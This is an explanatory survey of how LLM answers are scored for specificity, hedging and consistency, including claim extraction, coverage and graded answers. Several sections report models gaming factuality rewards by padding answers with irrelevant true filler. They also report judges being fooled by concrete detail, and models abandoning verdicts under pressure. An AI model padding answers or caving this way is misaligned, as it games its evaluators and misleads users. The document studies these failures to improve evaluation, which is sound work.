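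Resistance to pressure doesn't improve steadily with each release. Across the six kinds of challenge, GPT-5 kept its two-label hedging verdict in an average of 34.0% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 88.5% and the later GPT-5.4 in 66.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 12.5% of its two-label verdicts but 61.5% of its five-point scores, so the rating scale can matter as much as the model.

It is less clear whether current judges still prefer vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and neither of the 2026 studies had judges choose between a vague answer and a specific one.

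## Can a specificity score be gamed with irrelevant detail?

Yes, and fairly easily, because specificity programs don't take the question into account. The following reply to "Does moderate coffee drinking lower the risk of heart disease?" exploits this:

"William Harvey, who explained blood circulation in 1628, drank coffee with his brother Eliab. By 1652, Pasqua Rosée was selling coffee in London."

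For each reply, the table shows the specificity ratio from the study of earnings calls (specific items divided by words) and how many of the four possibilities used earlier the reply rules out.

| Answer | Specific items | Words | Ratio | Possibilities excluded (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The padded answer | 6 | 23 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Yes, by about 15% | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Yes, moderate coffee drinking lowers the risk by about 15% | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 3 |
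| No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Coffee affects the heart in several ways | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The padded answer has the highest ratio but excludes nothing. Suppose an evaluator screens out vague answers before a consistency check by requiring a ratio of at least 0.2. The screen would reject the full sentence about a 15% reduction and keep the padded answer. A model that repeated that history for every rewording of the question would then pass the check. If it got a date wrong, it would fail for a reason unrelated to heart disease.

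### Repeated and obvious facts

Checking the facts doesn't solve the problem. Evaluators often split a long answer into claims and check each one against a source. The share of claims the source supports is called *factual precision*, and the padded answer would probably score 100%.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could get a perfect score for a biography of Joe Biden by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. To test how far such tricks go, they trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. The table shows the results on FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision, with and without their fix, Core.

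| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model than Mistral 7B, but its uninformative biographies easily outscored Mistral's normal ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to produce a correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

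Core selects which claims to check. It starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". Each claim c from the answer then gets the weight

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h),

where h is a statement on the list and P(c | h) is a classifier's estimate of how probable the claim is, given h. A claim that follows from an obvious statement has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. "Harvey drank coffee with his brother" entails "Harvey drank coffee", for example, so only one of them can count.

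The same procedure penalises a model that makes claims that cannot all be true. If a text claims that a coin lands both heads and tails, splitting the claim in two guarantees that half of it is true. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the text scores 0% instead of 50%.

Some repetition comes from the evaluation itself. Evaluators often rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, which can copy information from one claim into another. *DnDScore* (2024) found that Core removed more claims after this rewriting, and it recommends filtering out duplicates so that they don't inflate scores.

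Core can keep a surprising claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. For example, it would keep "Pasqua Rosée was selling coffee in London by 1652" because the claim is neither obvious nor repeated. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional setting that gives claims from irrelevant sentences a weight of zero. But the setting judges whole sentences, so an irrelevant claim could still count if it shares a sentence with a relevant one.

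### What happens when training rewards detail

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any weakness in the score can therefore become a habit of the model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to give more factual long answers. For an answer with T claims, of which web searches support F, the reward was

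F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

- The first term rewards factual precision. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims.
- The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before.
- The third is meant to keep answers relevant. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

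The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers above the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
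| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, light weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the judge preferred the resulting answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both precision and detail with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts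 about immigration law.

The relevance term brought the win rate up to 54.4%. With a heavy weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The sizes of the weights help explain this. At λ = 0.1, going from 24 supported claims to 48 adds 0.1 × ln(49/25), or about 0.07, to the reward, which is almost as much as the 0.1 added for beating the original model's answer.

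The study had no human validation, so the win rates measure only GPT-4o's preferences. Those preferences also reflect overall quality, so a fall in the win rate could have causes other than irrelevant detail.

### Off-topic facts in long answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They call claims that are supported but irrelevant to the prompt "filler". For each method that produced long answers, they found filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, or roughly two fifths.

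Some of these answers are noncommittal but padded. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward.

The precision term rewards padding even when the separate reward for detail is switched off. A bare "I don't have any information about him" makes no checkable claims, so it would score 0. One true claim scores 1/2, and thirteen true claims score 13/14, or 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model instead described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. A biography of the right person with 10 of its 20 claims supported would score only 10/21, or 0.48, and 0.58 with the full relevance bonus.

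The run that produced these answers left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave much the same results. These results don't refute the 54.4% win rate, because both runs used only about a tenth of the original training.

Amatya and colleagues also tried a relevance filter, which uses a language model to label each claim and gives no credit for irrelevant ones. For the methods that wrote long answers, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions. On the general questions, their version of Chen and colleagues' method had higher precision than the untrained model before filtering (62.4% versus 61.8%) but lower precision afterwards (47.1% versus 49.1%). These differences are too small to rank the two models, but they show that counting irrelevant claims can change which model scores higher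 in a close comparison.

The filter removes too many claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. Filler therefore probably lowers precision by less than the measured drops.

A relevance filter can also let vague claims through. The researchers' labelling rules counted any fact about a person's life or work as relevant to a biography. A similar rule for the coffee question would accept "Coffee affects the heart in several ways". Repeated claims can pass too. In one biography, the claim that a woman was a community leader appeared twice in nearly the same words, and both copies counted as relevant and supported.

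### Requiring every sentence to be necessary

A stricter approach gives credit only to sentences that a good answer needs. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to training with rubrics, which list what a response to a particular prompt should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of rubric items that the response satisfies. This encourages long responses because it doesn't penalize extra text.

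Their reward, FORK, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence.
2. Each rubric item has one credit, which it divides equally among the units that help to satisfy it. If two sentences make the same point, each gets half.
3. A grader model sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it.
4. Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. Recall, R, is the usual weighted share of satisfied rubric items.
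5. The reward combines the two. When they have equal weight, it is 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a rubric for the coffee question has two items: whether coffee lowers the risk, and by how much. "Coffee lowers the risk by about 15%" satisfies both, so on its own it has a precision, recall and reward of 1 if the figure is correct. Adding the two sentences about Harvey and Rosée cuts precision to 1/3 and the reward to 0.5.

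On medical prompts, training with the usual reward raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but made responses almost four times as long. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, these responses beat the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. With FORK, recall reached 32.5%, and responses were about 45% longer than the original model's and won 68.0% of comparisons.

FORK can also be gamed. Because it judges whole sentences, a model can hide padding inside a necessary one. "Coffee, which William Harvey drank with his brother Eliab, lowers the risk by about 15%" would still have a precision of 1. One of the paper's comparisons is consistent with this concern. In a simpler version of the method, Ryu and colleagues split responses at line breaks instead of sentences, which made the units larger. The trained model's responses were then about a third longer, and its win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%.

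FORK also depends on the rubric. If an item asks only that the response "discuss how coffee affects the heart", a generic sentence could satisfy it and count as necessary. The grader is another weak point. When the model used for training was asked directly whether units were necessary, its answers had a correlation of only 0.534 with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The credit system is meant to improve on such direct judgments and seems to help. In a test on 40 responses, removing the units ranked least necessary hardly reduced recall until about 40% of all units were gone.

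### Judges that favour concrete detail

Several of these repairs rely on a language-model judge, and irrelevant detail may also mislead the judge. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias", in which judges give more credibility to responses with cited authorities, numbers and complex terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) states that this bias is harmful because judges neglect whether the details are correct, which encourages models to invent them.

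A related fault appears when a request is incomplete, such as when a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. A good response would point out the omission, but *OffsetBias* reports that judges tend to prefer a made-up summary, which is more specific but has only false details.

Detail can also mislead a judge when it is true but unimportant. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "distraction bias", a tendency to give irrelevant details too much attention. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, found that a small Qwen model preferred specific information even where general information was more relevant, though it also found that the model tended to prefer simple explanations to detailed ones.

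These findings needn't conflict with reward models' preference for vague responses, because broad coverage and concrete detail can both make a response look thorough.

A test for concreteness bias also has to control for length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses only pairs in which the worse response is at most twice as long as the better one, so length can still affect the result. An evaluator could control length more tightly by replacing a relevant detail with an irrelevant or false one of the same length.

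### Telling useful detail from padding

A detail is useful if it changes which answers to the question remain possible. An evaluator can test this by deleting the detail and checking whether the remaining possibilities change. Deleting "by about 15%" from the answer "Yes, by about 15%" leaves open whether the reduction is small or large. The padded answer leaves all four possibilities open, and deleting either of its sentences doesn't change that.

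An evaluator needs to remove duplicate details before running the test. If an answer gives the 15% figure twice, deleting either one changes nothing, so both would look like padding. The test also doesn't measure truth, because a false figure excludes as many possibilities as a correct one. Some details support an answer without narrowing it. "In a trial of 5,000 adults" rules out none of the four possibilities, but it gives the reader a reason to believe the answer, so an evaluator who values evidence should score it separately.

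Of the repairs above, FORK comes closest to meeting this test, because each sentence must help to satisfy a rubric written for that prompt. It would come closer if each rubric item named a question the answer has to settle, such as whether coffee raises the risk, instead of a topic to discuss.

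## Can checkable claims be extracted from hedged text before it is tested?

A program can usually extract a testable claim from a hedged answer that names something specific, such as "I think it was the Apache". It is harder to extract one from an answer like "It may, for some people". The program can discard the statement, keep the hedge or change the meaning, and the consistency score depends on which it does. An evaluator who extracts claims should therefore report how many questions yielded a claim.

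### From an answer to a list of claims

Claim extraction comes from fact-checking, where the evaluator looks for evidence on each claim. A consistency check can use it too, but the evaluator compares each claim with the claims from another answer. A model might answer the coffee question with "Coffee is a delightful drink. It cuts the risk by about 15%, and it improves alertness."

1. *Selection.* The program keeps only what someone could check, so it drops the first sentence as an opinion.
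2. *Disambiguation.* It uses the question to replace "it" with "moderate coffee drinking" and "the risk" with "the risk of heart disease".
3. *Decomposition.* It splits the remaining sentence into two claims, one about heart disease and one about alertness.
4. *Comparison.* The evaluator looks for conflicts between these claims and the claims from the other answer.

Losing context in the second step can create false contradictions. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Smith might oppose regulation in other fields, so a fact-checker could wrongly reject the claim. Similarly, "coffee raises cholesterol" and "coffee does not raise cholesterol" look contradictory even if the first came from a sentence about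 unfiltered coffee and the second from a sentence about filtered coffee.

The fourth step can also produce false alarms. If two answers contain ten claims each, there are 100 pairs to compare. If a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one pair is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Detailed answers would therefore fail more often than vague ones, even if they were no less consistent.

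### What the extractors leave out

FActScore, a 2023 measure of factual precision, splits text into "atomic" facts that each contain one piece of information. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), this method suits biographies but not much else. It extracts everything, including opinions, generic sentences and speculation, and it leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE, a 2024 system, reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds steps to clarify vague references and remove irrelevant claims.

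VeriScore, a method by Song and colleagues, extracts only *verifiable* claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with any details, such as time or place, needed to identify it. A language model extracts these claims from one sentence at a time, using the question and a few neighbouring sentences as context. The instructions in the prompt are to exclude opinions, advice, personal stories and hypotheticals, and to output "No verifiable claim" if nothing is left.

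VeriScore's prompt has no separate rule for "may" or for generic sentences. One of its worked examples drops a hypothetical, the suggestion that basketball history "might have been different" if a player had changed teams. But in the researchers' tests, the system extracted a claim about traits that "can be chosen", and annotators disagreed over whether it was supported by evidence that parents "could" select such traits. Some extracted claims were also too general to verify, such as "Martha had passed away."

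Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, is stricter about vague text. Its selection step discarded a sentence saying that a medical advance "could revolutionize transplantation" because "could" signals speculation. It also discarded a sentence about many archaeological discoveries changing our understanding of history because the sentence was too broad. If only part of a sentence is speculative, Claimify removes that part. It kept the claim that human activities threaten certain organisms but cut the warning that those organisms "may not survive much longer".

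Claimify doesn't remove every modal verb, though. It kept "can" in a claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second, presumably because a fact-checker could look up the figure.

Ambiguity can also leave an answer with no extracted claims. Claimify discards a whole sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means, even if part of it is clear. This avoids testing a misreading of the sentence, but a confusing answer can then go untested, just as a hedged one can.

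### How accurate is extraction?

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of SAFE's worst claims. But when the researchers ran that check on five texts, more than half of the claims it removed were relevant.

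Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods, all run with OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Annotators had labelled 63% of the sentences in these answers as containing a factual claim. In the table, a claim is *entailed* if it must be true whenever the source text is true. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Claims entailed (%) | Factual sentences that yielded a claim (%) | Other sentences that yielded none (%) | All sentences that yielded a claim (%) |
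|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6 | 99.5 | 6.5 | 97 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 43 |
| Claimify | 99.0 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 63 |

Claimify made the right decision about 91.8% of the sentences, compared with 79.0% for VeriScore and 65.0% for SAFE. The test may favour Claimify, because the annotators' guidelines excluded speculation and generic statements much as Claimify does, and one of the researchers helped label the sentences and settled disagreements. The figures cover all sentences together, so they don't show how well any method handles hedged ones.

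Missing context was a common problem for all the methods. When the researchers restored the full context to Claimify's claims, the verdict on whether web searches supported them changed in 11.5% to 12.5% of cases, depending on the search engine.

### Three ways to treat a hedge

Before testing a hedged answer such as "It may, for some people", an evaluator can delete the hedges, keep them inside the claim or convert them into a probability. The table shows each treatment of this reply to the coffee question and of the reply to the negated question, "It may not, for some people". The probability check requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The values for "may" are invented.

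| Treatment | Claim from the first reply | Claim from the second reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the hedges | Coffee lowers the risk | Coffee does not lower the risk | Contradiction |
| Keep the hedges | Coffee may lower the risk for some people | Coffee may not lower the risk for some people | Compatible |
| Treat "may" as 0.5 | 0.5 that it lowers the risk | 0.5 that it does not | Passes, total 1 |
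| Treat "may" as 0.3 | 0.3 that it lowers the risk | 0.3 that it does not | Fails, total 0.6 |

Deleting the hedges creates a contradiction that was not in the model's text. The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as a hedge. If the program deletes "may" but keeps "for some people", the claims become "coffee lowers the risk for some people" and "coffee does not lower the risk for some people", which can both be true.

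Deleting "may" also breaks the entailment requirement, because "coffee lowers the risk" doesn't follow from "coffee may lower the risk". VeriScore and Claimify have entailment rates of about 99%, which suggests that they rarely delete hedges that matter, although a language model judged most of the claims and could have overlooked a missing "may".

Extracted claims that keep the hedges represent the answers accurately, but the model can still avoid the check by hedging. Extraction still helps with longer answers because it separates hedged statements from any firm claims around them.

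Converting the hedge into a probability makes the result depend on the conversion. If m is the number assigned to "may", both replies receive m, and the violation of the negation check is

|m − (1 − m)| = |2m − 1|.

The same pair of replies therefore has no violation at m = 0.5 and a violation of 0.4 at m = 0.3. People attach quite different numbers to words like "may", so any choice of m is open to dispute. The conversion also ignores "for some people", which describes how many people benefit, not how likely the claim is to be true.

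A range is easier to defend than a single number. But if "may" covers anything from 0.05 to 0.6, the two replies could mean 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, so the model again passes the consistency check.

A fixed number would also let the evaluator apply the product rule, which otherwise can't catch a model that always answers "it may". If "may" is fixed at 0.5, such a model would fail the rule, but only because the evaluator chose that number.

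### Which hedges can an evaluator delete?

An extractor can safely delete some hedges before comparing two claims, but not others. "I think it was the Apache" and "I think it was the Navajo" are conflicting answers to the question of which tribe Geronimo led, with or without "I think". But "it may have been the Apache" and "it may have been the Navajo" are compatible, so deleting "may" would create a conflict that wasn't in the original text.

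Deleting a hedge can create a false contradiction if one speaker could sensibly apply that hedge to a claim and to its denial at once. Speakers can do this with "may", "possibly" and "some", but not with "I think" or with "probably" in the sense of more likely than not.

The test works only for pairs of claims. Someone can consistently say that A is probably true, that B is probably true, and that A and B are probably not both true. For example, if A and B are independent and each has probability 0.6, the probability that both are true is 0.36. Deleting "probably" from all three statements would make them contradictory.

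An evaluator could delete "I think" and "probably" when comparing pairs, but keep "may" and "some". The extractor should store the original wording, because a switch from "I think" to "definitely" may be worth reporting even when the claim stays the same.

### When no claim survives

If an extractor finds no claim in an answer, there is nothing for another answer to contradict. A program that passes every question unless it finds a contradiction will then pass the question.

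To prevent this, an evaluator can report *coverage*, the share of questions that yielded a testable claim. (Metropolitansky and Larson use the word differently, for how much of a text's verifiable content the extractor captures.) If a check compares two answers, a question counts as covered only when both answers contain a claim that bears on it.

The next table shows the effect for three invented models that each answer 100 questions and their negations. Model A usually gives a definite answer, model B usually hedges, and model C always replies "I have no comment".

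| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with testable claims in both answers | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Questions with a contradiction | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Consistency if untested questions count as passes | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Consistency on tested questions | 80% | 75% | Undefined |
| Coverage | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Tested and consistent, as a share of all questions | 72% | 15% | 0% |

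If the ranking ignores coverage, the model that never answers comes first and the one that usually makes testable claims comes last. A scores higher than B on tested questions alone, but 20 questions are too few to rank them with confidence. The 95% confidence interval for B's 75% runs from about 53% to 89%. The two models' tested questions may also differ in difficulty, so a fairer comparison would use only questions on which both made testable claims.

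The last row of the table gives no credit for an untested question. VeriScore treats empty answers in a similar way when it measures factuality. If web searches support S of an answer's C claims, the score is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S / C and R = min(S / K, 1),

and it is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims extracted from answers in the same subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and also gives an answer with no supported claims a score of 0.

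K penalises short answers as well as vague ones. On a set of questions that mostly needed brief replies, with K set to 4, GPT-4o scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku because its answers were shorter, even though a slightly higher share of its claims were supported (74.7% versus 72.7%). Coverage avoids this problem if it requires only one claim that bears on the question.

A coverage figure means little unless the evaluator names the extractor. On the same Copilot answers, the share of sentences that yielded a claim ranged from 43% with VeriScore to 97% with SAFE. Claims should also have to bear on the question, because otherwise a model could raise its coverage by adding irrelevant facts. Claimify's selection test doesn't measure relevance, because annotators were instructed to ignore it.

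### Comparing moral principles

Some consistency checks compare something more abstract than the claims in an answer. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, compare the moral principles behind answers to paraphrased questions. They chose moral questions partly because people often disagree about the answers, so there is no agreed answer key. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model writes five paraphrases of a moral question.
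2. The model under test answers each one.
3. A language model states the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, such as a general rule about what people should do.
4. Another program turns each rule into an embedding and measures the similarity between every pair.
5. A formula combines these similarities into a score, with higher scores meaning more consistency.

The formula combines average similarity with an entropy term. (It appears to contain a printing error, because it gives values of at least 1 whenever the average similarity is positive, while the reported scores are all below 0.7.)

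To validate the score, annotators judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, using 500 items from the dataset. The score correlated slightly better with their judgments when it compared extracted principles (0.592) than when it compared the answers directly (0.561).

Extraction considerably lowered some models' consistency scores. GPT-4 scored 0.641 on its answers but 0.438 on the extracted principles. The answers may have shared stock phrases that extraction removed, or the extractor may have stated the same principle in different ways. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction step can be inconsistent. An evaluator could measure this by running the extractor several times on one answer, since any variation would come from the extractor.

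SaGE can't record that an answer contains no principle, because its prompt calls for a rule with a judgment and an action and has no "none" option. If a model answers "It depends on the situation" to every paraphrase, the extractor might write "You should consider the circumstances" each time, which would give the model a high score. The extractor might instead take a principle from the question. If the question is whether it is wrong to lie to a friend and the model answers "It depends", the extracted rule could be "You should be honest with your friends", which is not in the answer.

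If the extractor invents a different rule each time, the same evasive answers look inconsistent. In one of the prompt's own examples, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting and the answer is never, but the rule goes further than the answer does: "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." A "no clear principle" option would let an evaluator count the answers that don't express a clear principle and report coverage.

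### Comparing answers aspect by aspect

*DCR-CONSISTENCY* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares each sentence of a candidate text with the whole of a reference text, which can be a source document or another answer from the same model. This needs far fewer comparisons than matching every claim with every other claim.

Given a candidate answer and a reference answer, a language model is prompted to list the aspects of the candidate, check whether each appears in the reference, and compare what the two answers say about it. The model gives a reason for each verdict. A second prompt converts the reasons into +1 for each consistent sentence and −1 for each inconsistent one. These values are rescaled so that the score is the share of sentences marked consistent, so three consistent sentences out of four give 0.75.

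This scoring method treats vagueness differently depending on which answer is the candidate. The prompt allows the candidate to omit information from the reference, but an example in the second prompt gives −1 for adding an aspect that the reference lacks. Suppose the two answers are "Coffee lowers the risk by about 15%" and "Coffee lowers the risk". The score should be 1 if the vaguer answer is the candidate, but the extra figure could lower it to 0 if the specific answer is the candidate. An evaluator should therefore run the comparison in both directions and report both scores.

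The prompt has no rule for a candidate without aspects. A language model could mark "I have no comment" consistent because nothing conflicts, or inconsistent because it doesn't match the reference. If both answers are "I have no comment", they would almost certainly pass. Bland sentences can also hide a conflict, because one inconsistent sentence out of two gives a score of 0.5, while one out of ten gives 0.9.

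The method did well in Cui and colleagues' tests. On summaries of news articles, its scores with GPT-4 had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.51 for an earlier method that also used GPT-4. On pairs of sentences with similar words but often different meanings, its AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.693 for BERTScore. But these tasks compare summaries with articles, or sentences with possible paraphrases, so they don't show how the method handles evasive answers.

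Cui and colleagues also use the reasons to rewrite inconsistent sentences. On the news summaries, one round of rewriting corrected 248 of 286 inconsistent cases, as judged by the same evaluator. Since that evaluator allows a candidate to leave information out, a rewriter could pass by making a sentence vaguer instead of correcting it. Comparing the number of specific claims before and after rewriting would show whether this happened.

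## When is a less specific answer the better one?

A vague answer is sometimes the best one. Suppose a user asks when a little-known painter was born, and the model has a 95% chance of naming the right decade but only a 30% chance of naming the right year. "In the 1880s" is much more informative than "I don't know" and misleads far fewer readers than "in 1884". Hedging the year would be less helpful. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

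Their scoring rule makes the comparison exact. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct date scores

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365),

where w is the length in years of the period that the answer names. An exact day therefore scores 1, and a period of a thousand years scores 0. The table applies the rule to the painter, with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Score if correct | Probability | Expected score |
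|---|---|---|---|
| On 12 March 1884 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| In 1884 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| In the 1880s | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| In the 19th century | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| I don't know | 0 | – | 0 |

Giving the year would score better than giving the decade only if the year's probability were above about 84%. Without the penalty for errors, the threshold would be 63%. The penalty thus helps set how much truth counts relative to informativeness, as do the trade-offs in Levi's and Dorst and Mandelkern's rules.

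Weakening an answer, for example from "1884" to "in the 1880s", also defeats a paraphrase check, so an evaluator needs a way to distinguish a model that drops only doubtful details from one that drops all details.

### Reference answers at several levels

An ordinary benchmark that lists only "1884" as correct would mark "in the 1880s" wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, replaced the single reference answer with a list that runs from fine to coarse, a format they call GRANOLA QA. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer is accurate if it matches any entry. Its informativeness is

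exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the finest entry it matches and λ sets how quickly credit falls. At λ = 0.5, the three entries are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The formula counts positions, so every step down the list costs the same proportion of credit, however much information it loses.

The researchers built lists for 12,452 questions by giving a language model short descriptions from the database Wikidata. A manual check of 124 questions found no false answers, but 9% of the examples had an ordering error and 6% included a trivial answer. They call an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question, as with "Earth" in reply to "Where was [X] born?" GranuScore's developers later used this dataset for training.

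One test for a trivial answer is whether it would still fit if the subject of the question were changed. The test needs no answer key, so it could help with consistency checks. "It may, for some people" answers "Does [X] lower the risk of heart disease?" for almost any X, so it fails. But a bare "yes" would fail too, so the test suits open questions better than yes-or-no ones.

Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG, a way to produce coarser answers. It samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. When asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958. DRAG should return "1958", which is correct even though all three dates were wrong.

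Ordinary answers from Google's PaLM 2-M, now a very old model, were wrong 50% of the time. DRAG and the prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut this to between 35% and 37%. With DRAG, about 20% of answers were correct but coarse and 7% were refusals, whereas a prompt that allowed refusals produced about 5% correct but coarse answers and 20% refusals. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of the coarse answers may be lucky guesses, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest "Russia" as a birthplace.

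### Weakening one claim at a time

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, only some of them doubtful. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, introduce Selective Abstraction, which weakens the doubtful claims and leaves the others alone:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims that each state one fact.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
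3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of weaker claims, each implied by the one before. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
4. It rates its confidence in each of these, and the program keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none qualifies, the program drops the claim.
5. The model combines the surviving claims into a new text.

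The series are mostly sound. In a manual check of 582 steps, 96.2% produced a less specific claim that followed from the previous one.

To measure what the new text has lost, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind fit each claim. If N is the number of people in Wikidata and n is the number who fit the claim, its information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. "Is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure inf with equal weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The information retained is the total for the new text divided by the total for the original. (Goren and colleagues call this "coverage", which is not the share of questions with testable claims.)

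The counts are rough. When an AI agent with web access estimated 500 of them independently, the resulting scores correlated at 0.75 with those from Wikidata but differed from them by 0.135 on average, which is more than the difference between the scores for London and England. The measure also doesn't depend on the question, so a birthplace counts fully even if the user asked about something else.

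Raising the threshold lowers the share of unsupported claims, which the researchers call risk, but also removes information. The table shows this for two of their published examples, gpt-oss-120b's answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak and the smaller gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor.

| Answer | Threshold | Unsupported claims (%) | Information retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
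| Marburg outbreak | 0 | 26 | 100 |
| Marburg outbreak | 90 | 14 | 83 |
| Marburg outbreak | 98 | 6 | 47 |
| George Cukor | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| George Cukor | 75 | 38 | 68 |
| George Cukor | 98 | 17 | 18 |

At a threshold of 98, roughly one in six claims about Cukor was still unsupported, so a stated confidence of 98 doesn't mean a 98% chance of being right. The text had also become nearly empty in places, as in the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

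Plotting risk against retained information for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the trade-off. Goren and colleagues compared this area for five models on 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark covering 38 subjects. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.7% on FActScore and 13.2% on LongFact compared with deleting the doubtful claims. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on FActScore.

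The closest baseline rewrote each doubtful claim once, without a series of weaker versions, and the method's average advantage over it was only 7% to 8%. The other five baselines each gave a single result instead of a curve. They included DRAG, asking the model to revise its whole answer, and asking it to verify its claims. Their risk was 4 to 26 percentage points higher on average than the method's at the same amount of retained information.

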